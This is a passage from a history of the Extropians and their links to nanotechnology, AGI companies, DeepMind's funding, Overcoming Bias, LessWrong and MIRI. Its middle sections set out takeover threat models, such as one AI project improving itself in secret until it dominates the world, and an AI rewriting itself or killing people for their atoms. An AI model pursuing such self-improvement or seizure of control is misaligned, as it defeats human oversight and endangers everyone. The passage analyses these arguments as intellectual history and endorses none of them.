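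Dafoe's programme at the institute had already left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ord later joined Forethought, a research group in Oxford with no ties to the university. Sandberg went to the new Mimir Center in Stockholm. Bostrom, who had set out 26 years earlier to bring transhumanism into academia, told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". He founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

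## Nanotechnologists and AI builders, from the Extro conferences to DeepMind, 1994 to 2010

Eric Drexler, who much later joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford, co-founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 with Christine Peterson, then his wife. This was five years before the Extropians list began. Foresight and the Extropians shared speakers, and some people in Foresight's circle later tried to build general AI.

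### Foresight came first

In *California Dreamin’*, the historian W. Patrick McCray traces Foresight back to the space enthusiasts of the 1970s. As a student at MIT, Drexler worked for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed giant colonies in space, and campaigned with the L5 Society, a club for people who wanted to live in such colonies. Keith Henson, one of the Extropians' early writers, co-founded the club. Carl Feynman, son of the physicist Richard Feynman, belonged to a branch that Pasadena teenagers started at their high school.

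In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed tiny machines that would build things by putting every atom in its place, and that could also copy themselves. If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine becomes more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler wrote that such machines could make almost anything cheaply, but could also do terrible damage if they kept copying themselves out of control. Foresight's first newsletter carried the motto "Preparing for future technologies".

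Drexler and Peterson recruited their first members from the space movement. Jim Bennett, a rocket entrepreneur who helped them, told McCray that they wanted an organization that would deal with the ideas and be less of a mass movement than L5. They also drew on the programmers of Xanadu, the publishing project that Hanson had joined in 1984 and that Drexler advised as a consultant.

This gave Foresight much better access to money than the Extropians ever had. John Walker of the software company Autodesk backed Drexler's ideas, and Mitch Kapor, who co-founded Lotus, was an early donor. Bennett remembered the typical donor as a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company went public and then gave Foresight a few thousand. Peterson thought programmers liked nanotechnology because it promised to do "with atoms what you can do with bits".

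Peterson spoke at the Extropians' 1997 conference about "radical high-tech environmentalists" and represented Foresight on a panel in 1999. *my EXTRO 3 perspective* (Bishop, 1997), a report to the list, describes lunch at the 1997 conference with Drexler, Carl Feynman and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, who told Bishop that Foresight's own conference had accepted his paper. Someone interested in nanotechnology could easily have belonged to both Foresight and the Extropians, and the Extropians didn't introduce people who had known each other since the L5 Society.

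### Merkle, Miller and Drexler

Merkle was already well known for helping to invent public-key cryptography, the method behind Chaum's electronic cash, in the 1970s. By the time of the Extro conferences he was working on nanotechnology at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto.

His talk at the first conference, in 1994, connected both subjects with a third. In "Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation", he treated the damage that freezing does to a brain as a kind of code. A codebreaker can recover a scrambled message by finding the original most likely to have produced it, without reversing every step of the machine that scrambled it. In the same way, future doctors might examine a damaged brain in great detail, calculate its most likely original structure, and then repair the brain with nanotechnology.

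This works only if different brains still look different after freezing. If two different memories leave the same debris, no amount of computing can show which one the patient had. Merkle's argument therefore turns cryonics into a question about how much information survives. That question is clearer than whether frozen tissue is "dead", but his argument doesn't answer it.

Goertzel remembers Merkle discussing medical nanotechnology on the Extropians list, so Merkle may have been a participant as well as a speaker. In 1999 Merkle joined Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, and later taught computing at Georgia Tech. Bitcoin uses one of his early inventions, the "Merkle tree", to summarise many payments in one short fingerprint.

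Mark Miller was a programmer who had worked on Xanadu and founded the company Agorics. Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences* lists two talks by him, "Computer Security as the Future of Law" in 1997 and "Authority Without Identity" in 2001. The second title describes the approach to security he spent much of his career on. Most computer systems check who someone is and then look up what that person may do. Miller preferred permissions that work like a car key, which starts the car for anyone who holds it. Each program receives only the keys it needs, so a malicious game can't read the user's letters unless it has been given a key to them.

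This was close to Szabo's interest in contracts that enforce themselves. In *EXTRO-3*, a report he sent to the list that weekend, Darren Reynolds (1997) took from Miller's talk the idea that technology is often superior to the law. He also reported a warning from another speaker, Sasha Chislenko, that people with the anonymity Miller promised might send out small flying robots to shoot anyone they disliked.

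Miller built his ideas into a programming language called E, wrote his doctoral thesis on them in 2006 and then worked on making JavaScript safer at Google. His later work directly continued the conference talks, but he had held these views since the 1980s, when he and Drexler wrote papers together on running computers as markets.

At lunch in 1997, Drexler told Bishop that he didn't share the objections of Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who was about to give the main talk at Foresight's conference. Smalley later argued in public that no robot arm could place single atoms, because its fingers would be too thick to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated molecules without such fingers. Cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but not that people can build the rigid, factory-like kind Drexler had in mind.

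When the US government launched a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, its planners largely ignored Drexler, according to McCray. Drexler kept working on the engineering and helped write a technical roadmap for molecular manufacturing in 2007, before he moved to Oxford.

### Five people on a panel

The 1997 panel, "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?", provides the best record of who discussed machine intelligence in person at the conferences before the Singularity Institute existed. In *EXTRO 3*, More (1997) told the list on 12 June that Marvin Minsky had agreed to chair the panel, though he was only "very likely" to attend. The programme that More (1997) circulated later that month listed four other panellists and gave the organisers' expected attendance for the conference as more than 200. Both reports sent to the list afterwards confirm that Minsky came.

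Minsky was the only one of the five panellists then known mainly for AI research. Robin Hanson had left the field for economics. Merkle was there as a nanotechnologist. Carl Feynman had helped design an early parallel computer while a student at MIT. Peter Voss was an entrepreneur who also sat on a panel about investment that day, and Reynolds liked his advice there to start your own company.

Of the five, only Hanson was certainly a regular on the list at the time. Yudkowsky was already arguing for superintelligence on the list, but he was not on the conference programme. Mostly different people therefore argued about AI on the list and at the conference.

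The panel also shows how low expectations for AI were that year. Reynolds titled his account "AI Researchers Make No Progress (again)" and summed up the mood as "We're not getting anywhere". He couldn't tell whether Merkle was joking when Merkle suggested that nanotechnology would solve the problem. Neither report records anyone mentioning safety.

The Extropians evidently had some influence on their famous guests too. Bishop reported that Minsky and Drexler both got Alcor bracelets at the conference "after years of prodding from friends". The bracelets list whom hospital staff should call to have the wearer's body put into cryonic storage.

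### Goertzel and the creed he disliked

Ben Goertzel was a mathematician who ran Webmind, an AI company in New York. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with Liron Shapira, he recalled that the early web was the first place he found a sizable group of people interested in thinking machines and immortality. The Extropians list was the centre of that group. He was annoyed that everyone there seemed to be a right-wing libertarian, since he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist", but he said there was nowhere else to go.

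Goertzel guessed that about a tenth of the list shared his and Yudkowsky's view that humans were nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence. The others imagined a future in which people had a few upgrades and were still in charge. Goertzel described SL4, Yudkowsky's later list, as an extremist offshoot for the first group.

He met Chislenko through the list and hired him at Webmind. Chislenko had left the Soviet Union illegally, and he detested governments. He specialised in software that recommends things to people by comparing their ratings with those of people with similar tastes, and had led a team working on this at Firefly, which Microsoft later bought. Chislenko took his own life in mid-2000.

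Goertzel wrote *The Extropian Creed* that September, and much of it is about his friend Chislenko, who once told him, only half joking, that people who couldn't pay for air should suffocate. Yet Chislenko gave away his ideas online and went out of his way to help young researchers. Goertzel thought the whole movement had the same contradiction. Max More imagined a superior being full of benevolence, while Hans Moravec told an interviewer that the fate of ordinary people hardly mattered, since robots would leave them behind "like the second stage of a rocket".

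Goertzel also doubted that the Extropians cared about the poor, because they wrote so little about how free markets would help them. Libertarians could reasonably argue that free markets would eventually make the poor better off, although he disagreed. He also compared the Extropians' creed to a religion, because it offered simple certainties to people who found ordinary life confusing.

The complaint about the poor is stronger because readers can check it against what the Extropians published. The psychological claims are mostly guesswork. Goertzel admitted that Chislenko was the only Extropian he had known well and that many others had happy personal lives. Moravec is also weak evidence about the group, since he is known only as an associate.

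Goertzel kept arguing with these people for years. On 1 October 2000 he answered a question on SL4 about his views and concerns, and the next day Brian Atkins forwarded the message to the Extropians list in reply to a critic of the Singularity Institute. Atkins told the critic that the institute should be the least of his worries, because other researchers planned to evolve their programs and the institute did not.

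Goertzel also says that Yudkowsky once visited Webmind and gave a talk about why the company should stop its work. If Chislenko was there, as Goertzel remembers, the visit took place by mid-2000. That is surprisingly early, because Yudkowsky was still in a hurry to build a superintelligence himself. He may have thought that only his own design was safe, which fits Goertzel's remark that Yudkowsky believed "he and only he" knew how to do it. It is also possible that Goertzel has the dates wrong.

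Despite the talk, Goertzel later worked with the institute. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces him as its former director of research, and Shapira says the institute sponsored some of his early work. By 2010 he was criticising it openly. A forum post, *Ben Goertzel*, quotes his essay on what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and lead to disaster. Goertzel accepted that AI might be an existential risk, but he objected that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, found no clear argument for the stronger claim, and had to construct one himself.

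### Voss's company and a new name for the field

Voss followed his own advice and started a company in Los Angeles, Adaptive AI. On 13 December 2002 he advertised on the Extropians list for one or two people to design intelligence tests for the company's system and train it (Voss, 2002, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*). The pay was mainly "equity and satisfaction", with a little cash. The post makes Voss a participant, but it doesn't show how often he joined in the discussion.

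Voss put "AGI" in his subject line and spelled it out in his first sentence as "Artificial General Intelligence", a name that was still new. Goertzel had been editing a book about machines that could think as broadly as people do, and wanted to call it *Real AI*. He worried that this would insult everyone working on narrower programs, so he emailed friends for suggestions. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel credits Shane Legg, a former employee, with the name he chose. He told the same story in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) and added that the name lacked "a certain pizazz".

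No copy of Legg's email has been found, but other documents support the story. Yudkowsky's chapter for the book, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The new phrase was therefore in the subtitle by 2002, and became the main title when the book came out in 2005.

Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before Legg, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and war for the same Foresight conference that had accepted Bishop's paper. Goertzel found out only years later. Legg probably coined the phrase independently, although someone around him could have picked it up from Gubrud's paper.

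### Shane Legg's route to DeepMind

Legg, a New Zealander who trained in mathematics, connects this circle to DeepMind more directly than anyone else. Not every stage of his career is equally well documented:

| Period | What Legg did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Worked for Goertzel at Webmind | Goertzel's recollections |
| 2001–2003 | Worked for Voss at Adaptive AI | A colleague's recollection |
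| From 2003 | Took a doctorate on machine intelligence | A biography from 2009 and the thesis |
| October 2009 | Gave a talk to London transhumanists | An advance notice and a report by someone present |
| 2010 | Co-founded DeepMind | Company records |

The colleague was probably David McFadzean, the list's former administrator. *The Future Is Extropian*, which he seems to have written, describes its author's work at Adaptive AI with Voss and Legg. The biography in *ExtroBritannia*, an announcement of the 2009 talk that circulated on extropy-chat, supports this indirectly. It says Legg worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, until he returned to university in 2003, but doesn't name the companies.

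Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), tried to define what the word "general" in AGI means. With his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he proposed scoring a machine on every task that a computer could set:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × (average success at the task)

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. A task with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about 1 in a million. A chess program would score a little for chess and almost nothing for anything else, however well it played. A machine that learned many tasks moderately well would score much higher.

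The definition doesn't rely on comparing the machine with a human, so it suits minds far above the human level. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the tasks. The definition is more useful for stating what researchers are aiming at than for testing machines.

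Legg presented his ideas to the British branch of Humanity+ at Birkbeck College in London on Halloween 2009. David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, counted an audience of 50 and thought the important slide was the last of the 43, which described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

No message by Legg has turned up on the Extropians list, extropy-chat or SL4, though he could have posted under a nickname. On the present evidence he was neither a participant nor an associate, since the London group was separate from the Extropy Institute. He knew the Extropians' ideas through two employers who had found each other and some of their staff in that circle.

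### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had been supporting the Singularity Institute since the mid-2000s. His money came with a large public event, the Singularity Summit, which may have mattered as much. The first summit took place at Stanford in May 2006, with Drexler, Peterson, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the speakers. An Extro regular would have recognised most of them, but the summit also had well-known scientists from outside the movement and a far larger audience than the Extro conferences.

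For the second summit, in September 2007, Thiel gave a party for about a hundred people at his house in San Francisco. Ronald Bailey, who had been on a panel at the Extropians' last conference, interviewed him that weekend for Reason's *Technology Is at the Center*. Voss was still promoting general AI that year, and Reason (2007) reported what he said about the benefits that very intelligent machines could bring.

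Thiel told Bailey that he gave to causes that would help everyone but no market would pay for. A project that might take 20 to 40 years was too slow for a company, and often too odd for a university or a government. He thought the institute was "a great example". He declined to put a probability on the singularity, but said that people in the early twentieth century would have been right to worry about a communist revolution even though they couldn't have put a probability on one.

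When Bailey asked about Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies, Thiel replied that they would then be left to "the evil people". He wanted free countries to go faster, so he was not funding caution in general. His view fit the institute's aims in 2007, when it still hoped to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one.

Their views stopped being compatible once Yudkowsky wanted everyone to quit building AI. In a September 2025 lecture, reported in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He had changed his opinion of Yudkowsky, but he had always opposed slowing technology down.

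### A party in San Francisco

By 2009 Legg was a researcher at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and computer game designer. They wanted to start a company with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family, to build general AI. Neither Hassabis nor Suleyman has any known connection with the Extropians.

Few investors would consider such a plan. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, according to the programme. Accounts of what happened next rely on people's memories. The journalist Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at Thiel's house, and that Thiel's firm invested in DeepMind in autumn 2010.

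Metz's book *Genius Makers*, published the same year, gives Hassabis a larger part. In its account, the founders had gone to the summit partly in the hope of meeting Thiel. Hassabis guessed that everyone else at the party would be pitching a company, so he talked about chess, which Thiel had played seriously. He said the game works so well because the bishop and knight are worth about the same but move so differently. Thiel invited the pair to come back the next day and explain their business.

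The two versions are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have introduced the founders to Thiel briefly and left them to persuade him. The introduction probably made it easier to approach Thiel, but the founders already planned to meet him and, as speakers at his summit, were likely to get the chance. The summit would have been harder to replace than the introduction, because it was one of the few places where a rich investor would listen to two researchers who said they meant to build a general intelligence. Thiel had funded it, and the Singularity Institute had organised it.

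## From the list to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, 2006 to 2013

On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky sent extropy-chat drafts of two chapters for Bostrom's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, one on common errors in human judgement and the other on the danger from AI. In *Two draft papers*, Hanson (2006) called the chapter on judgement excellent but objected to the main assumption of the AI chapter, that one isolated system could suddenly go from "negligible to overwhelmingly powerful". That November both men began writing for the blog Overcoming Bias. Its official subject was errors of judgement, but two years later they used it to debate Hanson's objection at length.

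### An Oxford blog with Extropian authors

Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006. Its authors used "bias" to mean a systematic mistake in thinking, such as overconfidence, and they hoped that people who knew the common mistakes could learn to make fewer of them. Hanson had won tenure the year before, which left him free to blog. He later said that the row over the Policy Analysis Market had helped his tenure case, because his colleagues liked that senators had denounced him. He became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute around the time the blog started.

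*Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a report from the blog's first week, describes it as part of the institute. nameandnature (2008), a reader with an online journal, still called it the institute's blog. The institute probably contributed little besides its name. According to Overcoming Bias' *About*, none of the supporting organisations paid the bloggers or necessarily endorsed their views. But an Oxford institute must have looked more respectable to a newcomer than the Extropian movement, which had its own handshake.

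LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* lists the 48 earliest posts, up to 14 December:

| Author | Posts | On the Extropians list before? |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | 24 | Yes |
| Hal Finney | 9 | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 5 | Yes |
| Peter McCluskey | 3 | Yes |
| Nick Bostrom | 2 | Yes |
| Guy Kahane | 2 | No known link |
| Paul Gowder, Nicholas Shackel, Adrian Tschoegl | 1 each | No known link |

Former participants therefore wrote 43 of the 48 posts. Neither Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute, nor Wei Dai wrote any of them. Finney, the second most frequent author, wrote about suburbs, genetically modified food and why people fail to do what they planned. He also reported the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that forecasters who held their views tentatively did better than those committed to one big idea, who did worse than random guessing.

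Judging by the titles and summaries, at least five of the 48 posts were about prediction markets. Others asked why academics are liberal and whether bosses prefer overconfident managers. None seems to have been mainly about AI, cryonics or nanotechnology, although the same people had been discussing those subjects for a decade. Within a week the contributors were disagreeing about how to define bias. Bostrom defined it as a non-rational factor that pushes beliefs in one direction, and Hanson defined it as an error that people could cheaply avoid. Yudkowsky preferred to start from observed patterns of error and worry less about the definition.

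The new subject suited Yudkowsky, who had already planned to attract programmers to his institute with a book on rationality. It probably also made the blog easier to join, since someone could want to make fewer mistakes without having any opinion on the singularity.

In Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com*, Hanson explained that he first called Overcoming Bias a "forum" because he expected its authors to talk mainly to each other while outsiders listened or commented. That would have been fairly close to a mailing list. Instead, he and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, though a few dozen people contributed. An old profile on the Alignment Forum describes Hanson as the lead editor.

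Readers could comment on Overcoming Bias. Under rules the blog published later, they were expected to stay on topic, keep each comment under 500 words, and normally have no more than two of the ten latest comments. On the Extropians list, by contrast, five people wrote more than half of the messages in a two-day sample from 1999.

### LessWrong and the newcomers

Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, in early 2009. The EA Forum dates the launch to early March, while the *Timeline of decision theory* gives February. The site started with his old posts from Overcoming Bias, which he had arranged in "sequences" for people to read in order. The Future of Humanity Institute also sponsored LessWrong. Hanson kept the older blog, which became mostly his own.

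LessWrong readers could vote on every post and comment. The scores were public, so they were harder to ignore than the Extropians' voluntary ratings of 2001.

Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, told readers of another mailing list why he now spent most of his online time on LessWrong. He liked its voting, high standards of clarity and logic, and easy-to-follow comment threads. He also warned that members expected newcomers to know the basics before arguing. John Mikes replied that he found Yudkowsky's writing long but exciting and the discussion mediocre, especially when he watched the points.

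Dai wrote more on LessWrong than on the Extropians list. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists 22 threads that he started on the Extropians list in about six years, and 24 posts on LessWrong between April and December 2009.

Most readers, however, had no history with the Extropians. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who became one of the site's best-known writers, had found the community only a few months before the 2008 debate. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, he recalls thousands of people following the debate. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them were former Extropians. The old list had about 2,000 authors, most of whom wrote very little. If a hundred of them had moved to the blogs, they would have made up a few per cent of the readers at most. So although Extropians wrote about nine-tenths of the first month's posts, they became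 a small minority of the audience. Yudkowsky's sequences still gave them far more influence than their numbers suggest.

Alexander recalled, in a passage quoted on a wiki page called *Overcoming Bias*, that most of the newcomers who joined around 2007 had also left for other projects by about 2012. Some went into AI and others into effective altruism, and a few founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught the blogs' methods in person.

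### Hanson and Yudkowsky argue about "foom"

The debate that Alexander watched took place on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages, collects the posts and later material. Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself very quickly.

Both men expected enormous changes. Hanson thought the next great innovation might make the world economy double about once a month. They debated whether one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world before anyone caught up.

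Yudkowsky's argument went roughly like this:

1. Until now, whatever did the improving has hardly changed while its products got better. Evolution made cats, but cats don't redesign evolution. People made modern science with the same kind of brain that invented farming.
2. A good enough AI could rewrite the part of itself that finds improvements, so each success would help it find the next one.
3. Below some threshold such an AI would get almost nowhere. Above it, the AI would race ahead.

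He compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the wheelbarrow covers the same distance every minute, but if its speed depends on how far it has already gone, the distance grows exponentially.

Hanson answered by imagining a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to make better tools, keep the improvements secret and come out only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then named the person who had come closest to trying it.

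Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became dramatically more productive than everyone else. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

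Yudkowsky's best reply was that Engelbart had improved the tools but not the brains using them. He thought the rise of human intelligence was a better comparison, because other apes couldn't copy what humans had and never caught up. Hanson asked why anyone should prefer that comparison to farming and industry, whose pioneers gained an advantage without taking over the world because their neighbours could copy them.

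They also argued about speed. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI might grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in a week, or about 66 doublings at one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said this wasn't his claim, since the AI might need years to reach the threshold, and a foom that took two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed it after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

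Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how hard it would be for AI to get past the human level. Yudkowsky argued that people waste most of their thinking on distractions and silly ideas, so an AI could get well beyond them just by correcting such flaws. Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean he knows how to make a car.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what would happen if Yudkowsky's plan succeeded. Yudkowsky still wanted the AI to follow his "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" instead of its programmers' values. Hanson said many people would still see an attempt to put such a machine in charge as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky thought this was like accusing someone who divides a pie fairly of imposing a personal taste for fairness.

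On the evidence available in 2008, Hanson had the stronger case about a single project. Yudkowsky's threshold depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and he had no measurement of that. But Hanson's examples from farming, industry and Engelbart's laboratory couldn't rule out a foom, because the inventors in all of them had ordinary human brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson told the audience that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to work on the possibility. Yudkowsky found it embarrassing that they still disagreed. Both knew a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that two ideally rational people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing. After years of blogging about how to overcome bias, neither had persuaded the other. They agreed that people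 should sign up for cryonics, and each wrote a post saying so.

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to make the argument more rigorous in a technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". The report has a section on local and distributed growth, which Hanson had raised on extropy-chat seven years earlier, and presents the whole subject as an open problem.

### From the everything-list to a new decision theory

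Dai's main contribution to LessWrong began on his own mailing list. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998), he invited the Extropians to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. He asked, among other things, how likely people should think they are to live in one universe rather than another. He recommended papers by Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark.

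By March 2010 Bostrom and Tegmark were both advising the Singularity Institute, and Schmidhuber had spoken at its summit. Dai had also visited the institute for a small workshop on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. He learned that many people there had been reading his Everything List for years. The list was still active in January 2026, although John Clark, an old Extropians regular, appears to have started 27 of its latest 30 conversations.

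The puzzle that best explains Dai's theory came from a LessWrong user, Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. In it, a completely honest being called Omega, which can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails.

Suppose the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for the money. Paying now brings no benefit at all, because the $10,000 was available only after heads. Before the toss, though, being the kind of person who pays looks like an excellent deal:

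| Policy | If tails | If heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it is right with probability *p* about both payers and refusers, someone who pays gets ½ × (10,000*p* − 100) on average, and someone who refuses gets ½ × 10,000(1 − *p*). Paying is better whenever *p* is above 50.5%.

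Two common decision theories give different advice before and after the coin toss. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent following either one would see the value of agreeing in advance to pay, but would refuse once the coin had landed tails. This matters for an AI that can rewrite itself, because before the toss it would have a reason to become an agent that pays. Its designers may not want it rewriting itself to make up for a bad theory.

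On 13 August 2009 Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a theory that avoids the inconsistency. It works in four steps:

1. Treat the agent as a program that takes in its memories and observations and returns an action.
2. List the worlds it cares about and how much weight each one gets. Keep every world on the list, whatever the agent observes.
3. For each possible action, work out what would happen in all those worlds. Include the effects on anything that predicts the agent, such as Omega.
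4. Choose the action with the best average result.

After tails, an ordinary agent stops considering the world where the coin landed heads. Dai's agent still counts the $10,000 in that world, so it pays. People later called this "updateless decision theory" because the agent doesn't update the weights it gives to possible worlds when it learns something. It can still act differently in different situations, since its observations help determine which action is best.

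The original version chose the best action for each observation separately, which can fail when copies of an agent need to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees 2, and they win only if they give different answers. Each choice depends on the other, so choosing them separately can leave both copies with the same answer. In February 2010 Dai fixed the problem by having the agent choose its whole policy at once.

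Updateless decision theory makes the most sense to someone who takes seriously the everything-list's subject, the idea that all possible universes exist. If they do, the universe where the coin landed heads is as real as this one, and an agent may care what happens there. Dai used Tegmark's version of that idea as his third example, and he had posted "a framework for multiverse decision theory" to the everything-list in 2002. *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarises the attitude as "You're all your copies at once." Dai said he was also combining ideas from LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had been discussing an unpublished theory of his own. Dai found some of his first readers on the Extropians list, but he worked out the theory elsewhere.

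A commenter called Caspian objected that there could be a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. An agent that might meet either should adopt the policy of paying only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. Defenders of the theory replied that someone facing Omega has little reason to think No-mega exists. This is sensible, but it makes the advice to pay depend on which strange beings the agent expected to meet beforehand.

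Others object to the theory's idea of rationality. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of a later relative of Dai's theory, considers a game in which a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only for people it expects to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Those people usually end up richer, but once the boxes are in front of them, each could get $1,000 more by taking both. On this view, a disposition can make people richer even when the actions it leads to are irrational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the theory's recommendations but treats them as cooperation with one's past self. That seems the easiest way to accept them, since people already understand why someone might keep a promise that is no longer useful.

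The theory also reached Oxford. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a report from Bostrom's institute, describes its own theory as a special case of Dai's.

Dai left a large gap in the theory. His agent has to estimate what would follow if its own program gave one answer rather than another, even though a program's output is a mathematical fact. He assumed that a "mathematical intuition" module would supply these estimates and admitted that nobody knew how to build one.

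### The Singularity Institute gets a new name

The institute came to work mainly on problems like this. From 11 to 18 November 2012 it held a workshop on "logic, probability, and reflection", where reflection means a system's reasoning about itself. An AI that rewrites its own program must judge whether the new version will reason correctly. But logicians have known since the 1930s that a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI might therefore have trouble trusting even a successor that reasoned exactly as it did.

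The institute was also giving up its other activities. The Center for Applied Rationality took over its rationality training, and Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Singularity Summit in December 2012. The institute planned to put most of the money from the sale into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). In May 2012, Dai had asked in a LessWrong post how anyone could ensure that such a team would be "sane enough".

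The sale included an agreement to change the institute's name, so that people would stop confusing it with the university. Yudkowsky had already joked at Jane Street that a better name would be the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. In the announcement, MIRI promised "a singular focus on research", and on its new website it described the change as a move away from "movement-building".

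The research group was still tiny. Four people took part in the November workshop, according to MIRI (2013): Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano from Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász from Google. Yudkowsky was the only one known to have been on the Extropians list.

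## Former participants on opposing sides of the AI risk debate, 2014 to 2026

By 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, most of the people arguing about the dangers of AI had never been on the Extropians list, and those who had been on it were divided. By 2026, Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban superintelligence, Bostrom had calculated that even a very dangerous attempt to build it might be worth the risk, and Perry Metzger chaired a lobby group opposed to new AI laws.

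Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More debated AI risk online on 9 January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the AI enthusiasts, compares the event to a revival festival because the same people were discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s. Vita-More told the others, "We're not aligned," after saying that they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

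### Yudkowsky's case for a ban

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a shorter statement that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, argues that AI will not stop at the human level, because computers usually go far beyond people soon after they can do a task. In the board game Go, for example, programs went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best. *The Problem* also argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that these would probably be the wrong ones if people built it with present methods.

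The claim about wrong goals matters most. Programmers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and nobody can reliably read its aims from the numbers. Yudkowsky calls such systems "black boxes", and he now regards his old Friendly AI project as a failure because the field went this way. In the January debate he said an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for their atoms. He had used nearly the same image on the Extropians list in 1996, when the prospect troubled him much less.

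Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. In the debate Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. The ban would have no end date, but Bostrom reports that the pair still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetic engineers have produced people clever enough to help manage it. Yudkowsky also put smarter people before AI in 1996.

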